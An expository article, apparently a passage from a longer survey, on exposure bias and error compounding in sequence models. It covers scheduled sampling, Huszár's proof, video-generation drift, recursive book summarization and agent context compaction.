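In the parsing experiment, the model read a sentence and wrote its parse tree as a sequence of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised F1 from 86.54 to 88.08. Dropout alone, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised it to 87.0, and the two together raised it to 88.68. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced exposure bias or only overfitting, since overfitting was a serious problem with just 40,000 training sentences. The model was already very sure of each next symbol, so its predictions would usually have matched the true symbols, and using them as inputs would have changed little.

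The effect was much larger in speech recognition. The model labeled each short slice of a recording, called a frame, with one of 180 sound categories, using the audio and the previous frame's label. The table gives the percentage of frames the model labeled incorrectly. The scores with true previous labels come from validation recordings and the others from test recordings, so the comparison between columns is approximate.

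| q during training | True previous labels | Its own previous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (baseline) | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| From 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| From 0.5 to 0 | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| From 0.25 to 0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Always 0 | 34.6 | 35.8 |

Several frames in a row usually have the same label, so the baseline had learned to rely heavily on the previous label and too little on the audio. Cohen and Carvalho's email program failed for the same reason. The models that trained mostly on their own labels did about equally well whether they were given the correct previous labels or their own, which suggests that they had learned to use the audio and largely ignore the previous label.

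Training only on the model's own output worked well in speech recognition, with an error rate of 35.8%, but ruined the captions. One likely reason is that the audio determines the correct label for a frame even if the model got the last frame wrong, while the correct next word in a caption depends on the words before it. Scheduled sampling keeps the original next word as the target even after those earlier words have changed.

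### Huszár's inconsistency proof

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that this choice of target can make a model learn the wrong distribution, even with unlimited data. The proof uses sequences of two tokens, x₁ and x₂. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P, and is zero only if they are equal. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimizes

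KL(P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)) + q · E_{z∼P} KL(P(x₂|z) ‖ Q(x₂|z)) + (1 − q) · E_{z∼Q} KL(P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂|z))

where z is the first token that the model reads, and E is an average over z. The first term covers the prediction of x₁. The second applies when the model reads the true first token, and it correctly compares Q with the probabilities of x₂ after that token. The last term applies when the model reads a token of its own. The target still comes from the original pair, whose first token the model has not seen, so it has no connection with z. Its distribution is just P(x₂), the overall frequency of each second token.

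If q is 1, the last term disappears and the best model is the true distribution. If q is 0, the second term disappears and the best model ignores the first token completely. For values in between, suppose that the model has learned the first token correctly. Bengio and colleagues did not pass the training signal back through the sampled tokens, so nothing in the later loss pulls the first prediction away from the truth. The best prediction for the second token is then a mixture:

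Q(x₂|z) = q · P(x₂|z) + (1 − q) · P(x₂)

Suppose the data contain only the pairs AA and BB, equally often, and q = 0.5. In eight cases where the model reads A as the first token, A is the true token in four, so the target is A. In the other four, the model produced the A itself, and the original pair was AA twice and BB twice. The target is therefore B in two of the eight cases, and the model learns to write B after A a quarter of the time. It also learns to write A after B a quarter of the time, so a quarter of its output consists of AB and BA, pairs that never occur in the data. With q = 0, both tokens are equally common targets after either first token, and half the output consists of these pairs.

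Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward learning which tokens are common at each position, regardless of what came before. This may help explain why the captioning model trained with q = 0 did so badly. It may also help explain why the parser trained that way often wrote sequences that were not valid trees, since a parser must track which brackets it has opened to close the right ones.

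The proof does not show how far a model will move toward this solution in practice. Huszár suggests that the captioning model did well because training stopped before reaching the optimum, perhaps helped by the schedule and the model's structure. In the speech task, the audio would still determine most labels even if the model ignored the earlier labels.

Huszár also attributed implausible text to log loss, which penalizes a model less for producing things that never occur than for missing things that do. Minimizing KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q) would penalize the model for generating samples that are unlikely in real data. This is hard to do directly, so Huszár proposed approximating it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones.

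### Targets for altered prefixes

DAgger avoids the inconsistency because its expert gives a new label for each state the learner reaches. In the two-token example, an expert asked to continue A would always answer A, even if the original pair was BB. Every target would be correct, so the model would produce no impossible pairs at any value of q. But DAgger would need someone to continue each altered caption, while scheduled sampling needs only the existing captions.

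Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, illustrate the problem with a translation whose reference is "The cat purrs". If the model has written "The dog", scheduled sampling trains it to continue with "purrs". The mistake was choosing "dog", but the gradient carries no information about how to correct that choice, because a tiny change to the model's parameters usually leaves the highest-scoring word unchanged.

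They solve this by giving the next step a weighted average of all the words' numerical representations, dominated by the highest-scoring word. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the loss for "purrs" can also lower the score of "dog". The table gives results for finding names in German text and translating German into English. Each score for the new method comes from the version that did best on that task.

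| Training method | Names, F1 | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| True tokens only | 53.32 | 19.11 |
| Scheduled sampling | 54.83 | 19.85 |
| Differentiable scheduled sampling | 56.33 | 20.60 |

This method improves how the model learns from a mismatched target but doesn't correct the target, which is still "purrs" after "dog". Goyal and colleagues also found that never using true tokens worked fairly well for names but made training unstable for translation. This fits the difference between speech and captions, since each label in the name task belongs to a particular input word.

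Developers still use scheduled sampling where one true outcome exists. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses it to train a network that predicts how a reactor accident unfolds. The chance of replacing the latest true state with a predicted one rises to 50% over the first eight passes through the data. The target remains the true next state, which is nearly right if the predicted state was close to the true one. *SMORE* (2026) also uses scheduled sampling for physical systems that change over time.

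*Reason2Decide* (2025) applies scheduled sampling between stages. Its model labels a clinical note or biomedical question, then writes a rationale for the label. During training, predicted labels gradually replace gold labels as input to the second step. However, if a predicted label is wrong, a rationale written for the correct label no longer matches it.

Training on predicted inputs can also do more harm than exposure bias. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that searches a long document in steps, each depending on the passages already found. At the document length used in training, a model trained on predicted passages performed about as well as one trained on correct passages, but it got worse noticeably faster as documents got longer.

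### How much errors compound in text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether a language model writes worse when it continues its own text. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue prefixes taken from either real text or its own output. If errors compound, the gap in quality between the two sets of continuations should widen as the prefix gets longer.

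Replacing the model's own prefixes with real ones improved automatic scores for the next 20 words by about 1% at most, and the improvement did not clearly grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Prefixes of 80 or 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters scored continuations of 60-token prefixes on a scale from 0 to 5. Quality averaged 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after the model's own text, while consistency with the prefix averaged 3.93 and 3.80, respectively.

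Shuffling the words of a real prefix, a severe form of damage, lowered the scores by 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model continued writing. He and colleagues call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it counteracts the accumulation of errors. They acknowledge that, by their measure, a model that ignored the prefix entirely would show no exposure bias, even though its text would be nonsense.

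In machine translation, the beginning of a sentence is often more accurate than the end, and researchers had attributed this to compounding errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation by training some models to write their translations backwards, from the last word to the first. If compounding were the main cause, the left half of these translations should have been worse than the right half, because the models wrote it second. The scores below are low because they compare half a translation with the whole reference.

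| Translation and writing direction | BLEU, left half | BLEU, right half |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, left to right | 7.90 | 6.60 |
| English to German, right to left | 7.11 | 6.45 |
| English to Japanese, left to right | 7.90 | 8.70 |
| English to Japanese, right to left | 7.45 | 9.24 |

The left half of the output was more accurate in German and the right half in Japanese, regardless of which half the model wrote first. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar, because English and German tend to put the main part of a phrase before its modifiers, while Japanese puts it after them. In the languages they tested, the more accurate half also contained more common and predictable word sequences.

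Errors did compound to some extent. Giving the models the true previous words during testing improved the half written second more than the half written first, in all four language pairs and both directions. For English to Chinese, written left to right, the left half gained 1.70 points and the right half 2.64. Some of this gain may not come from removing errors, because the true words also reveal how the reference is phrased, which would raise the score of a translator whose own wording was different but equally good.

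Arora and colleagues found stronger evidence of compounding in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using a version with 117 million parameters. It continued 50-token prompts from Wikipedia, up to a total of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia served as the expert. At each step, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the expert's:

error at step t = E[log(o(wₜ | prefix) / p(wₜ | prefix))]

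Here o is the expert's probability for token wₜ, p is the model's, and the average is over tokens that the expert would choose. Let ε be the average error on true prefixes and R(l) the total error over l tokens on the model's own prefixes. Without compounding, R(l) would be lε. The excess is therefore

excess error = (R(l) − lε) / (lε)

The total grew faster than in proportion to length, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic. The size of the excess depended on how they chose tokens from the model's probabilities:

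| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Keep the five best candidate texts (beam search) | 69.7% |
| Always take the most likely token | 61.0% |
| Draw tokens according to the model's probabilities | 39.4% |
| Draw with the probabilities made more even | 24.8% |

Even an excess of 70% means that the total error was 1.7 times what it would have been without compounding, while the T²ε bound would allow it to be hundreds of times larger over a text of this length. The first two rows also include an effect that has little to do with training. Text made up of only the most likely words is unusual and often repetitive, so even a perfect model would produce unfamiliar prefixes if it always chose them. Drawing tokens according to the model's probabilities gives a fairer estimate.

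That still leaves 39%, compared with the 1% to 3% He and colleagues found. Arora and colleagues studied longer texts, and their measure can become very large when the model gives almost no probability to a token the expert would choose. He and colleagues used measures with upper limits, so a few very bad predictions had less effect on the result. The expert in the GPT-2 study had also been trained only on human text, so its probabilities may be unreliable after a strange prefix.

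Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's accuracy on human text, predicts these errors poorly. In the GPT-2 study, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on true prefixes, but only 0.40 with the average error on prefixes the model generated.

### Measurements on newer models

Recent studies often use this kind of measure for *distillation*, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher's probabilities are available, so researchers need no stand-in for the human writer. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the excess-error measure for this purpose. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a student model's total error when it continues its own prefixes with its total error when it continues true ones. The student processes images and text, and the test used 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. The gap between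 the two totals widened as the answers got longer. However, this gap would widen even if each token added the same amount to it, so the result shows exposure bias but not necessarily compounding.

Evidence is mixed on whether factual accuracy falls as a text goes on. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies that found more factual errors later in a text and another that found no increase in hallucinations in longer descriptions. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that current models were more accurate early in a long answer than later. Accuracy could fall because earlier mistakes cause later ones, or because models do worse as their input gets longer.

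To separate these causes, the study edited the models' answers to a DNA task, changing whether the earlier parts were correct while controlling for length. This task was used because its parts depend little on each other, so an edit does not change the right answer to the next part. The study reports that both earlier errors and answer length affect later accuracy.

### Video models trained on their own frames

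Video generators that produce a few frames at a time have the same problem, and it is easier to see. Each group of frames, or chunk, depends on the chunks before it, so small errors in color or texture can build up until the picture is oversaturated or blurred. Researchers call this *drift*. These generators are usually diffusion models, which produce each chunk by removing noise, just as diffusion policies produce actions.

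With teacher forcing, the model learns to remove noise from a real chunk while reading the real frames before it. A variant called Diffusion Forcing adds noise to those earlier frames, but they still come from real videos. If the model read its own generated frames instead, the usual loss would need their true continuation as a target, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains that no such recording exists. If the real video shows a cat and the model has drawn a dog, the next real frame is the wrong target for the same reason that "purrs" was.

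Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, replace the target for each frame with a loss on the whole video. The model generates a complete video from its own frames, and training adjusts it so that its videos as a group become statistically more like real ones. Nothing has to match a particular recording. They tried three versions of this loss:

- *Distribution matching distillation* (DMD) minimizes KL(Q‖P), the direction that Huszár recommended. It adds noise to a generated video and has two networks estimate how to remove it. One was trained in advance and represents real videos, while the other keeps learning from the generator's current output. The difference between their estimates indicates how to make the video more realistic.
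- *Score identity distillation* (SiD) also compares these two networks, but uses a different measure of distance.
- A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains another network to tell generated videos from real ones, and trains the generator to fool it.

Generating whole videos during training would normally be slow, so Huang and colleagues used a model that needs only four noise-removal steps per chunk and passed the training signal through one of them. With DMD, training took about 1.5 hours on 64 high-end GPUs.

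They compared the methods on VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality and agreement with the prompt. The model generated three frames at a time (in its compressed format) in one test and one frame at a time in the other, which requires three times as many steps.

| Frames read in training | Loss | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Per frame | 83.58 | 80.34 |
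| Real, with noise | Per frame | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Real | DMD | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real, with noise | DMD | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own | DMD | 84.31 | 84.26 |
| The model's own | SiD | 84.07 | 83.54 |
| The model's own | GAN | 83.88 | 83.27 |

Models trained on real frames lost between 2.2 and 5.7 points when they generated one frame at a time, while those trained on frames they had generated lost at most 0.6. When generating three frames at a time, DMD with real frames did no better than the best per-frame training, so the improvement did not come from the new loss alone.

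Quality still fell when Huang and colleagues generated videos much longer than the five-second ones used in training. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) attributes this to another input shift. The model stores a processed version of each earlier chunk, and in a long video it computes these versions from combinations of frames that never occurred in training. *Relax Forcing* (2026) notes that a successor, Self-Forcing++, can generate videos lasting minutes, but that reducing exposure bias does not fully prevent the decline in quality. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites work that found color shifts and blurring even without a mismatch between training and use.

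Some generators have a second feedback loop. *GeoStream* (2026) estimates the 3D shape of a scene from frames it has generated and uses the estimate to guide later frames. An error in one frame can therefore affect later frames through both the image and the estimated geometry. During training, the model takes both its own frames and the geometry estimated from them as input.

In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) restore a target for each step. They give a frozen copy of the generator the same noisy chunk twice, once with a drifted history and once with a clean one. The difference between the two predictions shows how the drifted history affects the result. About 95% of this difference stayed the same when they changed the random noise, so a small add-on network could learn to correct it. The add-on sees only the drifted history and learns to match the frozen model's prediction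 with the clean one. The frozen model labels the state the generator actually reached, as a DAgger expert does.

Wang and colleagues then generated new videos with the correction active and added them to the training data, as in DAgger. They also trained the add-on to reduce the drift each prediction would cause in the next chunk. They measured drift as the average image quality of a video's first fifth minus that of the whole 50-second video. The original generator scored 11.27. With correction, it scored 1.65 when the clean histories came from the generator and −0.16 when training also used 40 real clips. Self Forcing scored 1.08 on the same prompts, although viewers comparing the last ten seconds preferred the version trained with real clips in 83.9% of judgments.

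In a smaller test, training on videos from the uncorrected generator removed 66% of the drift. Adding the DAgger data raised this to 70%, and training against drift in the next chunk raised it to 73%. Wang and colleagues also took the noisy chunks from the real video while keeping the generated history. The chunks and the history could then show different scenes, and drift increased.

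## Summarizing whole books from machine-written summaries

The generators in the previous section each extended one long sequence. A language model can also process a long text as a tree, by summarizing each part separately and then summarizing the summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built such a system from GPT-3, a language model that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The average book in their training data was roughly 60 times that length.

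OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) mainly tested whether a model's own summaries of smaller parts of a book could help people supervise its summaries of the whole book. Labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and at least another hour to summarize it, so they could not judge thousands of book summaries directly.

### The summary tree

The system summarized a book as follows:

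1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarized each one in at most 128 tokens. These tasks are the *leaves*, at height 0.
2. The program joined 10 to 13 neighboring summaries, and the model summarized the result. A typical book had about 20 of these tasks, at height 1.
3. The program then joined up to eight summaries at a time, and the model summarized them again, until only one summary remained. This usually happened at height 3.

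The model read the book itself only in the leaf tasks. Along with its main input, it received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so that it would know who the characters were. An error in one summary could therefore spread to summaries of later parts of the book as well as to higher-level summaries.

Combining summaries in a tree limits how many times each fact is summarized. The model wrote over 200 summaries per book, but a fact from chapter one passed through only four of them on its way to the final summary. If the model had kept one running summary and rewritten it after every passage, the same fact would have passed through about 200. As an invented example, suppose each summary turns 5% of the true statements it keeps into false ones. After four summaries, 81% of the surviving statements would still be true, and after 200, almost none would be.

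### Auto-induced distributional shift

Wu and colleagues trained a single model for all levels. They first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1, but the single model worked better, as one would expect from the bounds for shared policies in Foster and colleagues' analysis. Labelers wrote example summaries for behavior cloning. They also compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a *reward model* learned to predict which one the labelers would prefer. Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score higher with the reward model.

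Tasks above the leaves took summaries as input. Paying people to write hundreds of these summaries for each book would have been too expensive, so the best existing model wrote them. Labelers then summarized this machine-written text or compared two summaries of it. Each machine-written input therefore had a target made for it, unlike in scheduled sampling.

But training produces a new model, which writes different leaf summaries from its predecessor. For example, the old model might list events one by one, while the new one combines them and leaves out minor names. At height 1, the new model then reads a kind of text that was not in its training data. Wu and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, a shift in a model's inputs caused by its own outputs. Each round of training causes it again. Wu and colleagues thought it was worse higher in the tree and later in the book,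 where more of the model's own writing comes before each task.

They did not systematically measure this shift, but found that extra training at height 0 generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. Better leaf summaries evidently helped more than any mismatch hurt, although the shared model may also have become better at summarizing in general. Separating these effects would require comparing the new model with a copy retrained on the new leaf summaries.

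### Training from the bottom up

Wu and colleagues started training at the bottom of the tree because training the upper levels is wasteful while the leaf summaries are still poor. They first trained only on the *first leaves*, the 10 to 13 passages below the first height-1 task. Next they added that height-1 task, which completed the *first subtree*. Finally they trained on the *full tree*, drawing tasks from every level. They moved to the next stage when the model seemed good enough, without a fixed rule.

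This order resembles forward training, and the growing dataset resembles DAgger's.

| | Forward training | DAgger | Book summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One per step | One for all steps | One for all levels |
| Order | First step to last | Whole runs from the start | Lowest level first, then the whole tree |
| Who produces the inputs | Finished policies for earlier steps | The current learner, sometimes with the expert | The best existing model, sometimes older ones |
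| Earlier data | Separate for each policy | Kept | Kept |
| Targets | Expert's action in each state | Expert's action in each state | Labelers' summaries and preferences for each input |

Training the shared book summarizer on upper levels also changes how it writes leaf summaries, whereas forward training keeps the earlier policies fixed. DAgger accounts for changes in the policy by collecting new inputs in every round. Wu and colleagues did this only in part. For reinforcement learning on the full tree, they generated the trees ahead of time with the model they started from, and sometimes reused trees from older models. They then trained the model on a group of neighboring tasks and the task directly above them. The upper task used the new summaries as input, but the tasks below it still used input from the stored tree.

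The reward model was a second source of mismatch, since it had learned from comparisons of earlier outputs. Reinforcement learning also treated each task separately. If a leaf summary left out a clue that mattered later, its reward did not fall, even though the higher-level summary suffered. Wu and colleagues ask whether generating trees during training, or rewarding larger parts of the tree together, would work better. They note that larger episodes would give the model more realistic inputs but cover fewer trees for the same amount of computation.

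### Results for whole books

The main test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and both rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

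Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than for any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level, but the two kinds of rating are not directly comparable. Labelers rated an individual task against the text the model had received, but a final summary against the book they had read. The final rating therefore includes mistakes from every level, even if the last step summarized its input perfectly, so a drop like this would occur without any input shift.

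Training on the full tree was not clearly better than training on the first subtree. The table compares the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. BookSum is a collection of books with reference summaries. ROUGE measures how many words or word sequences a text shares with a reference, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning. In NarrativeQA, a separate model answered questions about a book or film script using only summaries of it.

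| Test | First subtree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| BookSum, ROUGE-1 | 43.19 | 41.51 |
| BookSum, ROUGE-2 | 10.63 | 10.46 |
| BookSum, BERTScore | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 21.55 | 21.03 |

The first-subtree model was never trained above height 1, but it did about as well at heights 2 and 3 as the other model. One likely reason is that the tasks are similar, since each involves shortening a piece of prose. The result suggests only that training at one upper level carried over to the others. It does not show that training on machine-written summaries is useless, because this model had already been trained on them at height 1.

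The NarrativeQA scores above come from the joined summaries one level below the top. Using only the final summary lowered the full-tree model's score from 21.03 to 18.47. The last step dropped details that some questions needed, as any large reduction in length would.

### Why the final model got worse

The last full-tree model that Wu and colleagues trained was noticeably worse than the one before it, so they used the earlier model for their other results. In an appendix, they suggest several reasons why full-tree training was disappointing. They had done little tuning of the largest models' settings because each run was so expensive. The input summaries also got worse toward the top of the tree, and labelers agreed less when the inputs were less coherent, so moving to the upper levels too early would have made the training signal noisier.

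The mix of training tasks may also have been wrong. Only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning were leaves, compared with about nine in ten when the system summarizes a book. The best full-tree model lost some quality at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But the final model was worse at every level, so the task mix is a less likely explanation for the last drop.

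Most of these reasons explain why full-tree training failed to help, but not why more of it did harm. Wu and colleagues say they have no good hypothesis for the harm and cannot rule out a bug or random variation between runs. Wu and colleagues suspected the reinforcement learning because the behavior cloning and reward models had not become much worse on lower-level tasks. Elsewhere they say auto-induced shift may have made training harder. Without a measurement of the shift, the failure is weak evidence that the shift did serious damage.

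### Grading against the input or the book

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage". The next level of summarization received this false statement as input. Wu and colleagues had told labelers to judge each summary only against its direct input, so a summary that repeated the proposal would count as accurate, and one that left it out might lose points for omitting an important event.

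Under this rule, every task in the tree can earn a high rating while the final summary is wrong. The rule also hides omissions. If two characters come to resent each other through many small incidents, each incident may be too minor for a chapter summary. The resentment then never reaches the upper levels, and nobody penalizes the summaries there for omitting it.

The rule does have advantages. Labelers can work quickly because they don't have to read the book, and the model can always do what the target requires. If labelers judged a summary against the book while the model still saw only earlier summaries, they would penalize the model for inherited errors it couldn't detect, and it might learn to write vaguely or to guess.

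Wu and colleagues describe an alternative in which both the labeler and the model use the lower summaries as aids and look up the original text when necessary. The task at each level would then be to summarize that part of the book itself, and the top-level rating would measure the real goal. Looking up the source would help most when the summaries contradict each other. The researchers chose the simpler rule because their models could read only a little text at once, and because the alternative would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

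### Adding source passages to the tree

Later models could read enough text for researchers to try the model's half of this idea. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model family that can read 128,000 tokens. They cut books and legal cases into chunks of 8,000 tokens and merged the summaries level by level, without training the language model further. In one version, an additional program picked out important sentences from the source, and the model received them together with the summaries at each merge. In another, the sentences replaced the summaries.

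The table shows results for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. PRISMA breaks a summary into individual facts and compares them with those in an expert's summary, counting both false and missing facts. The last column comes from a manual check of one novel's summaries.

| Method | PRISMA, books | PRISMA, legal cases | Claims correct, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, text cut off at the model's limit | 35.2 | 41.5 | 60.0% |
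| Merging summaries | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging summaries with source sentences | 45.6 | 49.7 | 72.7% |
| Merging source sentences only | 23.5 | 42.7 | 48.8% |

Adding source sentences helped on all three measures, as expected if merging had introduced errors that the original text could correct. However, a check of one novel cannot establish how large the gain is. Source sentences alone did badly because they often described a single event at length or focused on minor details, while summaries covered more of the plot in the same space. The study does not report errors separately for each level, so it cannot show how quickly they build up.

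Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses in a tree with only one merge. They define a system's *fidelity*, ρ, as its score divided by the ideal score, and write it as a product:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

- ρ_task is the best score that any merging step could reach from perfect notes on each chunk, relative to the ideal score. It is low when the task depends on connections between chunks.
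- ρ_agg compares the actual merging step with the best possible one, using the same perfect notes.
- ρ_model compares the merging step's score on the actual notes with its score on perfect ones.

The last factor includes both inherited error and input shift, because it does not measure how well a merging step trained on actual notes would perform.

Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on texts of 128,000 tokens. Dividing the text into chunks worked better than a single pass for summarization, question answering and finding a number of a given rank in a long list. It failed at identifying a hidden speaker in a script, because the clues were spread across many chunks. The result also depends on what the model returns from each chunk. To find the second-smallest number in the whole list, the model has to return the two smallest numbers from each chunk, because the second-smallest number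 overall may be the smallest in its chunk.

They also prove that dividing the text must work better beyond some length if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length while the loss per chunk stays bounded. Better long-context models would increase that length, so the advantage in these tests may not hold for newer models.

### Whole books in one prompt

Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so most books no longer need a tree of summaries. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 classics, the longest nearly 600,000 tokens. They compared the resulting summaries with ones the same models wrote from memory. Language models judged which summary was more complete.

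Having the text helped on average, but not for every book. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest in the set, some judges strongly favored the summaries that certain models wrote from memory. Summaries of *Ulysses* from memory also did better in most tests. A model that wrote a less complete summary with the text than from memory had evidently failed to use much of what it read. Fu and colleagues did not test a tree. Their judges looked for completeness, so the study provides little evidence about false statements.

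Other studies of single-pass summaries also find that models leave things out. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 leading models on legal cases that often exceeded 100,000 tokens. The models omitted important information more often than they invented it, and they did worse as cases got longer. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared language models' summaries of 150 novels with human-written ones and found that the models focused disproportionately on the endings. A tree avoids this problem at the lowest level, where every passage gets its own summary.

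Direct comparisons have tended to favor trees. *NexusSum* (2025) also reports that a hierarchical system beat earlier methods on BookSum by 30.0%, but it took the competing scores from previous studies, which used different language models. The direct comparisons rely mostly on models from 2024, and the studies of newer models do not include a tree. It is therefore unclear whether a tree still improves summaries by the strongest models.

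### Checking summaries against the whole source

Long contexts also let a model grade a summary against the original book, which Wu and colleagues could not do. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this by giving models a text and a summary and asking whether the summary contains false statements. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and false summaries, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
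|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.670 |

Accuracy did not fall for every model. There were only 100 summaries of the longest texts, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 at that length is wide, from 0.65 to 0.82, and its apparent decline could be chance. Even the best of these graders was wrong about one time in six, which would add considerable noise to any training that used its judgments.

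Splitting up the checking can create another chain of errors. In one version of the test, the model compared each short piece of the summary with the matching part of the book, and the summary passed only if every piece did. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct pieces, it will reject 40% of correct ten-piece summaries. Checking piece by piece lowered the accuracy of an older model, DeepSeek-v3, from 0.67 to 0.50 on the longest texts, while GPT-5.2 stayed about the same.

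*ReadingMachine* (2026) summarizes a set of documents, then checks for claims that the summaries dropped and restores them. The number of missing claims stayed high, and even rose, over repeated passes. One reason is that the system wrote each summary from scratch in every pass, so it could lose claims it had just restored. The count may also be too high, because the check can count a claim as missing when the summary states it in more general terms.

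### Summaries rewritten many times

Repeated summarization is still common in software agents, whose records of past actions can outgrow any context. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which an agent works until its context is full, summarizes what matters and continues from the summary. Later summaries build on earlier ones, like the running summary of a book. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary can only lose more information about the original record.

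*MaxIM* (2026) gives a limit on this loss. Let H_t be the full history at update t, z_t the current summary and Y_t whatever the agent needs to predict. The loss is the information that the history would still add about Y_t for someone who already has the summary. If each update loses at most ε, then under certain assumptions

I(Y_t; H_t | z_t) ≤ tε

Here ε refers to updates of the model's own earlier summaries, so the bound is linear only if the model still summarizes well when working from those summaries. The loss can be zero if the summary has room for everything that matters. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in the agent's final task will grow faster than linearly, because a false entry can also influence which records the agent looks up for the next summary. It also predicts that errors will stay flat if the agent keeps the raw text and can return to it. *ConCise*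 (2026) offers the simpler precaution of adding new notes without rewriting the old ones.

Experiments show that some errors accumulate and others do not. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of model calls, mainly translations, and found that the content became increasingly distorted. Less random word choice and stricter instructions reduced the distortion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studied how certain a text sounds after repeated rewriting. Some of the distortion leveled off, but medical paraphrases sounded more and more certain compared with the source. A consistent bias like this is worse for a long chain than random errors, which may partly cancel out.

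Current models can also preserve specific facts well. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that analyze data. On one benchmark, most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed after every rewrite of their memory. But on short tasks, where there was little to compress, rewriting lowered scores by 8 points for agents that tended to stop early.

The false entries that remain can be harmful because nothing marks them as false. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed agent runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. The proposed remedy, similar to grading against the original source, is to have a model check every entry in a new summary against the record and remove unsupported ones before the agent reads it. This stops an invented entry from reaching the next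 summary, but it cannot restore anything the summary left out.

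## A running sum over many turns: language models reading their own mistakes

An agent may call a language model hundreds of times on one task, and each call reads what earlier calls wrote. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that such chains cannot stay correct for long. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t, which shrinks exponentially. LeCun applied this to single tokens, but the formula is the same for longer steps. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its assumptions:

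- The chance of an error is the same at every step.
- Errors are independent, so one does not make another more or less likely.
- The model never recovers from an error.

To find the task length H that a model completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
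| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a single-step benchmark, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

### Replies to the argument

Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula fits poorly because a language model reads its earlier output at every step, and cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text.

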